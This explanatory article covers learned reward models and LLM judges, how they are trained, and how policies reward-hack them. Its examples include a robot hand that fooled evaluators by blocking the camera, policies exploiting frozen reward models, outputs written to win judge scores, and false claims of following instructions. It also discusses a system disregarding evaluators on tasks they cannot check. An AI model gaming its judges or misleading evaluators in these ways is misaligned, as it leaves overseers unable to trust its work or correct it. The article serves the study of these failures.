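# AI systems as judges of other AI systems, and what this does to reward hacking

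## Hand-written objectives and the proposal to learn the judge instead

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more frequent. The system in training is called the policy, a term that strictly means a rule for choosing an action in each situation, often with some randomness. In a video game, the situation is the picture on the screen and the action is a push on the joystick. For a language model, the situation is a user's question and the action is the text of the reply.

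The policy learns about its goal only from the reward, not from examples of correct actions, so someone has to decide how to compute that reward. The older practice is to write a program that computes a hand-written objective, such as a game score, the distance travelled or the number of software tests passed. The newer practice replaces the program with a second AI system, a learned judge, that scores the policy's output, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. Learned judges range from small networks fitted to people's choices to large language models that grade in words. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as central to how developers now steer language models.

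Developers turned to learned judges partly because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Another argument for them is safety, since a system that can recognise good work should give bad work a high score less often than a few lines of code would.

### Reward hacking

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the usual example of a hand-written objective going wrong, a policy trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. Instead, the policy circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. Although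 the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. It is also called reward gaming or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that the boat's learning algorithm did its job, and that the fault lay in the task it was given. They add that a slight error in the objective may do no harm if the algorithm is too weak to find the loophole, but a lot of harm if the algorithm is strong. So the objective has to improve as algorithms get stronger.

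Correcting an objective by hand is slow. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave out these conditions before seeing the failure that makes them obvious.

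Many such cases are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses might ordinarily correlate with its success at cleaning. But if a designer rewards it for using bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain, and the amount it uses would no longer indicate how well it cleans.

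Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one that would express what the designers care about. The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward. They proved that this almost never holds over the full range of policies, including those that choose at random. Unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, one of the two rewards would have to be constant, which makes it useless as a goal.

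The reason is roughly geometric. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. Two different rewards are like two compass bearings. Unless they coincide, some direction of travel makes progress along one and loses ground along the other. The theorem doesn't establish how much true reward a policy will lose, or whether training will move it in that direction at all. But it covers every imperfect proxy, including learned judges, so the case for learned judges has to be that they are hacked less often or less severely in practice.

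### Goals that resist code

Many tasks lack even a ready-made number like a game score to start from. The designers' own understanding of the goal is also largely tacit, so they can recognize a good result more easily than they can define one.

Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula, printed in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a sum that grows with the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward speed. The robot did flip, but the researchers described the result as a lot less elegant than the flip they later obtained without any formula. The formula has no term for grace, or even for landing upright, and it is hard to think what a term for grace would be.

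Summaries of news articles show the same difficulty, with more data. The standard formula, ROUGE, counts how many short word sequences from a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers used ROUGE as the reward and had human raters judge summaries of 100 articles, with five raters for each summary. The policy trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on two versions of the measure but wrote the least readable summaries of the models compared. The raters preferred a policy that mixed the ROUGE reward with ordinary training on human-written summaries, so the formula was of some use when it wasn't the only objective.

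ROUGE may have been a poor measure of summary quality even before anyone optimised for it. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE scores with human judgements of 2,500 summaries and found that the scores were hardly any use for identifying the ones people liked. A summary can get the story wrong even if it shares most of its phrases with the reference, and an excellent one may share few.

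Honest advice is even harder to check. A program can check whether a reply contains a warning or cites a document, but not whether it left out the one fact that would have changed the reader's mind, because that depends on who is asking and why. Wang and colleagues count truthfulness and safety among the properties that are hard to define with a simple algorithm.

### The suggestion of 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed a dozen or so partial remedies for reward hacking, one of which was to stop treating the reward as a fixed formula. They described the policy as adversarial to its reward, because training searches for any way to raise its value while the formula cannot respond. A reward function that was "its own agent", able to explore and act, might be much harder to fool. It could look for situations that the policy rates highly and a human rates poorly, and so find loopholes while they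 can still be closed.

They said the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they did not spell out. In the same section, they warned that learned rewards are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network can go badly wrong on them. A learned reward that takes in something as complicated as an image may give absurdly high values to some inputs that no one has examined, and a policy trained to maximize reward may find them.

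OpenAI ended its account of the boat race with a more modest version of the idea, suggesting that a very small amount of human feedback on how the boat was doing might have been enough to stop it going round in circles.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Half a year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained policies on simulated robots and Atari video games without giving the policies access to the true reward. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from human ratings and rankings, but mostly on much simpler tasks.

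Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its environment and received rewards from a neural network, the reward model. The system took pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the clip "in which better things happen", declared a tie or pressed "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" pairs and used the rest to keep training the reward model.

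Fitting the model means turning choices into numbers. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score, and the scores add up to a total for the clip, R. The researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the two totals:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Equal totals give a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network until the chances it assigns fit the choices people made. Since people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

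They asked people to compare clips because people did this more consistently than they gave absolute scores. To choose the pairs, they trained several reward models at once and sent out the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI estimated that the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience over the same period. At a second and a half per clip, the 900 pairs came to about 45 minutes of footage, so the reward model alone scored nearly all of what the policy did. This makes the method practical because it needs little human time, but it also means a mistake in the reward model can steer the policy for a long time before a person happens to see the result.

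On the standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought policies nearly to the level of those trained on the true reward. In one task, a four-legged walker, policies trained on human choices did better than those trained on choices generated from the true reward, apparently because the raters had instructions to prefer a robot that stood upright. Training worked less well on the Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, policies improved on most of them, but the Q\*bert policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because a clip of under two seconds is too short to make sense of that game.

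### Where the learned reward failed

Christiano and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered. In one test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training and did not update the reward model after that. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, so the same rally repeated indefinitely. A program that read the true score made the comparisons, so careless rating cannot explain the failure. The reward model had learned part of the goal correctly, and the policy maximised that part.

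*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the policy keeps exploring after the feedback stops and reaches situations about which nobody has expressed a preference. The reward model has to extrapolate in these situations. Some of its estimates are too high, and training draws the policy towards the situations it overestimates.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up on nine Atari games, made the effect easier to see. The researchers froze reward models that had already trained a successful policy and used them to train a new policy from scratch. This did not help significantly in any of the nine games, and in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) the results were much worse. The reward model's score climbed while the true game score collapsed. When people, or a program standing in for them, kept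 supplying fresh comparisons, the researchers saw only temporary dips of this kind. They concluded that continued feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games. That seems fair for Atari, where a viewer can usually tell within seconds that the play has gone wrong.

The simulated robot hand failed in a different way, which fresh comparisons would not have fixed. OpenAI's researchers wanted the hand to grasp an object, and evaluators judged it from video. The policy learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object. The evaluators approved because the video gave them little sense of depth, so this looked like a grasp. The reward model may well have predicted their approval perfectly. More clips from the same camera would have brought more approval and more confidence in the wrong behaviour. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people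 estimate how far away things were.

In Pong, the reward model mispredicted what the evaluator preferred, while with the robot hand the evaluators misjudged what had happened. In both cases the policy collected a high reward for poor work, much as the boat did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly states that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious specification errors but can still produce reward hacking, even in simple environments.

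### The argument in four premises

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the experiment into a research programme and explicitly listed two assumptions behind it, which are premises 1 and 2 below. Premises 3 and 4 are implicit in the challenges they list and in the condition that Amodei and colleagues had set two years earlier. All four must hold for a learned judge to solve reward hacking.

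1. A judge can learn goals that nobody can code. Leike and colleagues argue by analogy: networks learn to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either, so with enough data they should be able to learn what a user intends. The backflip supports them. So does *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which people preferred summaries from a policy trained on a learned reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE. The robot hand shows the limit, since a judge that learns from people's verdicts also learns whatever those people get wrong.

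2. Judging is easier than generating. Someone who cannot do a backflip, or program one, can still tell a good one from a bad one. If this is true of most tasks, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves, and a judge need not be as capable as the policy in every respect. Krakovna and colleagues make a claim that sounds much the same, that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. That supports premise 1. A goal can be impossible to write down and still be as hard to judge as to achieve.

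3. A judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs stays accurate on optimised ones. Developers can measure how often a judge agrees with people on a sample of outputs, but training does not leave the policy producing that kind of output. It moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. The frozen reward models in the Atari games had each trained one policy successfully, and three of them failed badly with the next. Leike and colleagues thought reward gaming solvable in principle by improving the reward model, and called the question of whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach.

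4. Developers can keep the judge strong enough as the policy improves. In 2017 this took a person with a few seconds to spare for each pair of clips. It takes more when the output is a long program or a research paper, which few people can assess quickly and some cannot assess at all. Leike and colleagues proposed that systems trained on simpler tasks should help the human evaluator with harder ones, each generation assisting in the training of the next. They did not know whether small errors of judgement would die out along such a chain or accumulate.

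## Kinds of learned judge and how a score trains a model

A learned judge takes in a task and at least one attempt at it, and returns a verdict that a program can turn into a number. Some judges also receive the correct answer, and some write an analysis before giving a score. The training procedure usually gets only the number, so it cannot recover anything the judge overlooked.

### Reward models

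A reward model for text is usually a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and the last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next word. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard replacement layer, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. The resulting model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, without an explanation.

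Developers fit this model to comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt, the response that a person chose and the response that the person rejected. The link between scores and choices is the one that Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips, the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is easier to work with when written in terms of the difference between two scores:

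$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is a response's score, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first. If the first response leads by 1 point, that probability is about 73 percent. It is about 95 percent for a lead of 3 points and 27 percent for a deficit of 1 point.

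To fit the model, the training procedure computes a loss for each pair, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores the rejected response 1 point higher than the chosen one, P is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. If the chosen response is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. The push on each pair's scores is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.73 when the rejected response is 1 point ahead, 0.27 when the chosen response is 1 point ahead, and 0.05 when the chosen response is 3 points ahead. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs the model still gets wrong.

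The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Each comparison is also between responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean that a response is acceptable, and a reward model can rank eight bad answers without indicating that all of them are bad.

The difference between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. If 73 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is 1 point, whether they found A slightly better or far better. Tidy formatting that everyone slightly prefers can therefore raise a score more than avoiding a serious factual error that most raters miss.

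Developers can also get a reward model without changing the last layer. They train a language model directly on the comparisons, then score a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the starting model (the logarithm of the ratio, times a constant). Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model. They trained both types on the same data, starting from the same six small language models. The implicit type was usually less accurate when they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language, because its scores depended more on the particular words. On maths and code, which neither type had trained on, it did as well or better. Two judges trained on the same data can therefore have different weaknesses because they compute the score differently.

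### LLM judges

A developer can make an LLM judge by prompting a language model, without adding a new layer or collecting comparisons. The prompt contains the task, the output and some grading instructions, and the model replies with a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9, with rules about helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and following the user's instructions precisely. Whole numbers produce many ties, so they averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A judge that puts 60 percent on a 7 and 40 percent on an 8 gives a score of 7.4. Razin and colleagues describe a variant in which the judge answers whether a response is good, and the probability of the word "Yes" is the reward.

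The judge can also compare two outputs and name the better one. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls to the judge, whereas scoring each answer separately takes eight, so Liu and colleagues mostly used single scores. If the instructions contain a rubric, the judge rules on each criterion separately and a program combines the rulings, for example by taking a weighted average, as in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026).

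Giving the judge a reference answer makes its job much easier. On a physics problem, it only has to check whether the policy's answer means the same thing as the reference, instead of working out whether the answer is right. A language model should accept "one half" when the reference is 0.5, whereas a program that compares characters would reject it. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system for training AI agents in which rules compare the policy's answer with the reference, and an LLM judge takes over when a rule fails to run. Somebody must already have the answer for this to work, so it is of little use for essays or advice.

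### Judges that reason first

Many recent judges write an analysis before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that writing a critique makes the model identify what matters in each case, such as a program's logic rather than its comments, so it can weigh considerations differently from task to task.

Training such a judge usually rewards only the verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a judge that reads the full record of a coding agent's work, reasons about it and answers YES or NO. During reinforcement learning, the judge received +1 if its answer matched the result of the software tests and −1 otherwise. Only a small part of its training data, used before reinforcement learning, included written-out reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge on grades from several leading models, using the median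 grade for each criterion, and also does not supervise the judge's free-form reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that correct verdicts don't show that a judge's critiques are sound. This seems right, especially for a choice between two outputs, where guessing is correct half the time. A judge can learn to reach the usual verdict for a poor reason and then go wrong on outputs where a good reason would lead to a different verdict.

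Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges in two stages. In the first, a small model learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. In the second, the small model practised scoring and received a reward that fell with the square of its error. An error of 1 point earned 0.99, an error of 3 points earned 0.89, and an unusable answer earned −1. The second stage mainly taught the model to produce well-formed answers, reducing the share of malformed ones from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent.

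Reasoning also makes a judge slow. In the same experiments, the researchers set aside four machines with eight graphics processors each to run the reasoning judge, as many as they used to train the policy.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

All the judges described so far can be outcome judges, which give one score to a whole solution. A process reward model scores each step. This is a small technical change for a reward model, because its last layer can produce a number at the end of every step as well as at the end of the text. Scoring each step makes the feedback more precise. If two errors in a derivation cancel out, an outcome judge that looks at the final answer gives it full marks, while a process reward model can mark down the line where the first error occurs.

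It is difficult to find out which steps are good. *VICT* (2026) lists the usual sources of these judgments as labels, another learned model, or search. Search means finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the choice between scoring each step and scoring only the final answer as a trade-off between a richer signal and the cost of annotation and computing. To score every step of a twenty-step solution, a developer needs twenty verdicts instead of one.

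### Judges in training and judges in benchmarks

The same model can be used as a reward or as a benchmark judge. A judge used as a reward scores the policy's outputs during training, and every score changes what the policy does next. A benchmark judge ranks finished models, and no model is trained on its scores, so its mistakes can make a ranking wrong but don't change how a model behaves.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses different judges for training and evaluation. Its last stage trains the policy against a reward model from the Skywork family. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes one model in that family as a leading single-number model fitted with Bradley–Terry. The Rufus-Air developers evaluated the result with Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The score rose from 83 to 89 on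 hard prompts and from 39 to 53 on creative writing. This is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the Skywork score, although the two judges may well favour the same features. Performance on competition maths, which the developers also checked, hardly changed.

*Rubricon* (2026) separates the jobs less completely. The researchers trained a model on 1,204 health prompts and tested it on 500 others. They used machine-written grading criteria for training and expert-written ones for testing, but the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applied both sets. If the trained model had learned phrasing that led Gemini to mark criteria as met too readily, its test score could have risen along with its training score.

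Even when a benchmark judge isn't used in training, developers who train ten versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score are selecting for whatever that judge gets wrong, though much more weakly than training does.

A judge's performance on a fixed set of examples is also a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the larger model's scores about equally well, but the policies trained with the two kinds of judge turned out very differently.

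### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If one answer in five is good, the chance that all eight answers in a batch are bad is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. Best-of-8 with a perfect judge would therefore raise the success rate from 20 to 83 percent, but a real judge sometimes picks the wrong answer.

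The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using this method in one of its software engineering tests, where an internal judge chose among several attempts. Moonshot also used a judge to choose training data. It simulated conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools, had an LLM judge check each one against a rubric, and kept only those that passed. Models trained on data filtered this way learn to produce more of what the judge accepts, so the judge's preferences affect the model's weights and not just which answer the user sees.

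### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning repeats this process many times, and it learns from the bad answers as well as the good ones. A widely used method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. The procedure then works out an advantage for each answer:

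$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training changes these probabilities.

Suppose the judge scores each answer 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it, and accepts one of the eight. The mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5. If the judge accepts four, each gets only about 0.9.

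| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a strong push, which is useful when a policy solves a hard problem for the first time. But if the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer and rejects the other seven in the group, the bad answer gets the same 2.5 that a correct one would. When the judge accepts all eight or rejects all eight, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

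Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, so it doesn't matter that those scores have no natural zero. It also gives the best of eight poor answers a positive advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in scores count as much as a large one. If seven answers score 7.0 and one scores 7.2, the last gets an advantage of 2.5, the same as a 9 would get against seven 2s. When the answers are about equally good, a judge's slight bias towards bullet points can therefore steer training as strongly as a real difference in quality would. Not every developer divides by the standard deviation. For training agents, *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gives a formula that only subtracts the mean. Under that formula, the answer with the 7.2 would get 0.175 and the answer with the 9 would get 6.125.

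Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in an accepted answer becomes more likely along with the good ones. This effect partly averages out over many prompts, but scoring each step addresses it more directly.

Two further methods limit how fast and how far the policy moves. GRPO stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved outside a set range in one round of updates. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, that range was from 20 percent below the old probability to 30 percent above it. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's outputs differ from the starting model's. Wang and colleagues give this as the standard form of training on human feedback. *SWE-Critix* uses the penalty, but Liu and colleagues left it out because it didn't improve their results.

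### Feedback from AI instead of people

The comparisons in these procedures don't have to come from people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the preferences. Liu and colleagues credit the method to *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. The "constitution" was a short list of principles in ordinary English.

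The training had two stages. In the first, a model replied to harmful requests, criticised each reply against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, a model read a request, two replies and a principle, and chose the reply that fitted the principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on people's judgements of which reply was more helpful, then used it to train the policy.

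In this version the AI feedback still passes through a reward model, but many later systems use an LLM judge's grade directly as the reward. People then write the judge's instructions and review only a tiny fraction of its verdicts. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy is now optimising "another model's approximation" of human values, including that model's blind spots and habits of language. That is a fair description of the risk, though human raters have blind spots too, as the example of the robot hand in front of the camera showed.

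### Where laboratories use learned judges

In most developers' reports from 2025 and 2026, programs check the results where they can, as with software tests or maths problems that have a single answer, and learned judges handle much of the rest. *GLM-4.5* (2025), an earlier report from Zhipu, explains that the company combines sources of feedback because rules are precise, human annotators bring nuanced judgement, and AI feedback is available in quantity. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the companies whose recent reports describe rewards of this sort.

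For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 compared its own answers in pairs, guided by rubrics, and the resulting ranking served as the reward. Moonshot kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers to stop its standards from drifting, and hoped that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to writing. A separate judge looked for factual claims that the provided material didn't support.

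For tasks with detailed instructions, Moonshot used a program to check things like length and an LLM judge to check subtler requirements. It added another check for false claims of having followed an instruction. Liu and colleagues added a similar safeguard to their grading prompt after early trials produced policies that wrote text designed to get high scores.

Long reports need still more judging. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a model to write research reports. One reward measures how much of a rubric the report covers. Another uses a judge to label each sentence as material, supporting or non-essential, where a sentence is material if removing it would change the advice. A further call to a judge assesses the style of the whole report. *AgentOmnia* names computing such rewards as a main bottleneck in training. Its developers save some time by sending each answer to the judge as soon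 as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the batch.

Developers now also use judges in areas where rules might seem sufficient. Zhipu used judge models alongside other evaluation systems to give pass-or-fail rewards in maths, science and coding. Liu and colleagues cite research from 2024 that had already used reasoning models as judges in safety training.

There is less agreement about which kind of judge to use. *GLM-5* combines rules, reward models that return a single number and LLM judges that write out an evaluation. Zhipu says the single-number models are efficient and give steady scores, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. It says the LLM judges are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The company uses both so that each can make up for the other's weakness.

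*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced single-number reward models with a judge that writes its evaluation using a rubric. The judge is the policy itself, so the same network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities together. DeepSeek says that this makes the scoring highly robust, because the model can use all its reasoning ability when it grades, and that it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

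Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all publish their models' weights, and two of the three have had a model grade its own work on tasks where no program can check the answer. This can only help if the model gives higher grades to answers that are better than the ones it usually writes. The companies with the strongest closed models may train them differently.

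## Is judging easier than generating?

Premise 2 is that judging an output is easier than producing it. This seems intuitive, since most people can hear that a singer is out of tune without being able to sing. Researchers call the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them the generation–verification gap. The premise combines several claims that rest on different grounds, so evidence for one may only weakly support the others.

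### What "easier" can mean

The computational claim is that checking a solution can take less work than finding one. Suppose a driver wants a route that visits every town on a map exactly once, uses only existing roads and ends where it started (a Hamiltonian cycle). Checking a proposed route through 50 towns means looking up 50 roads and confirming that no town repeats. Finding a route by trying every order could mean going through about 3 × 10⁶² of them. Computer scientists know faster methods, but none that is fast on every map. They use the name NP for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P for problems that it can also solve quickly. Most believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve.

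*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" To answer the first, a language model has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, or several in a row if the answer is longer, while the second only requires it to choose between "yes" and "no". Psychologists have long studied the same difference in human memory, since people often recognise a name that they could not recall.

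The statistical claim is that a model has to learn less to judge than to generate. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs needs only a boundary between the two, and ears and snouts may be enough to draw it. A network that draws cats has to learn the whole distribution, meaning how fur, legs, lighting and everything else in such pictures go together. Sorting is easier because the network can ignore most of the picture, but for the same reason it may classify a drawing with perfect ears and five legs as a cat.

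The assisted claim is about checking with help. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a large program, but can quickly check someone else's report of which input makes the program fail and which line is at fault. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) relies mainly on this claim, because another AI system could provide the help.

Davidson and colleagues also describe an aesthetic gap. People can recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it. The simulated robot's backflip was another example. The aesthetic gap is probably what most people have in mind when they find premise 2 obvious. It is also the hardest version to test, because there is no objective measure of quality to check the judge against.

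### Rejecting and accepting

A judge needs to find only one serious flaw to reject an output, but has to rule out all serious flaws to accept it. A referee who finds a wrong sign on line 12 of a proof can stop reading, while one who finds nothing has to decide whether the proof is sound or they missed an error. If the referee notices an error in any given line 90 percent of the time, a proof with one error gets through one time in ten.

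The assisted claim helps only with rejection, because a programmer can confirm a bug that an assistant reports but has nothing to confirm when it reports none. Leike acknowledges that the two of them might still miss some of the problems in the code. The case where the assistant reports no bug matters more for reward hacking, because a policy gets an undeserved reward when the judge accepts something it should have rejected.

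### Leike's argument

Jan Leike and his colleagues made premise 2 one of the two explicit assumptions of their 2018 research programme, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In the 2023 talk, Leike explained why the programme needs it. AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks doesn't improve. He expected training on human feedback to begin failing around the point where the tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

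To get past that point, he proposes using AI systems to help people evaluate, and he defends this with the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Besides P and NP, he gives the example of sport, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they can't play well. If they couldn't tell, he says, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know who was good. He also mentions smartphones, because buyers can work out which one they prefer without being able to build one.

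Leike accepts that judging is not always easier than generating. It is much easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way, since anyone can check one but only the holder of the secret key can make one. Leike claims only that the principle holds for the things he is interested in, which include academic research.

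The plan then proceeds in levels. Developers first train an assistant on level 1 tasks, which people can evaluate reliably by themselves. Level 2 tasks are those that people can evaluate with that assistant's help. Writing a large program is an example, if the assistant is good at finding bugs and people can confirm the bugs it finds. An assistant trained on level 2 tasks then helps people evaluate level 3 tasks, and so on. For instance, a person might need help to check a complicated test that demonstrates a bug.

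Leike said the weak point is knowing which level a task is on. People cannot directly check an assistant's work on the higher levels, so they need some other reason to trust it. A trained system might also detect that a task is beyond its evaluators and disregard what they want. Leike said he did not know how to solve this.

### Wentworth's counterexample

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that P and NP support premise 2 much less than they seem to. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, verifying is easier than generating among problems that are easy to verify, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of other problems.

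He gives an example where judging is harder than generating. The generating task is to write a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. A single line that prints a word is enough. The judging task is to determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For example, a short program can search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds one. Determining whether that program halts requires knowing whether arithmetic is consistent.

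The usual reply to the halting counterexample is that it compares unequal tasks. The producer supplies one program of its choosing, while the judge must handle every possible program. An overseer only has to check the output in front of it, and it can reject anything it cannot assess. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for contradictions in arithmetic can ask for a simpler program. Similarly, it takes precise instruments to tell whether a pile of sand is a millionth of an inch over six inches high, but a customer who wanted a tall pile can ask for more sand. On this view, the counterexample would matter only if some output were easy to produce, hard to check, and impossible to replace with a clearer one.

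That reply works well when the producer is trying to be clear. It works less well when the producer is looking for outputs that only seem clear, because the overseer won't know to send them back. Wentworth argues that everyday examples hide this difficulty. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake, and the same goes for catching fraud. The intuition that judging is easier is weaker when the judge must get every case right and someone else can choose the cases to fool them.

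Defenders of premise 2 can fairly answer part of this. Delegation only needs a judge that catches cheating often enough that it isn't worth the risk. They also fall back on the assisted claim. Certifying that software is secure is very hard, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place and the defender has to look everywhere. But someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by breaking in. Even in contests to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, people can usually see the trick soon after someone explains it.

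Neither side has a conclusive case. Researchers would struggle to confirm an example of a flaw that people cannot recognise even when told about it, because they would have to recognise it themselves. They can, however, look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, or test judges in areas where the correct answer becomes known later.

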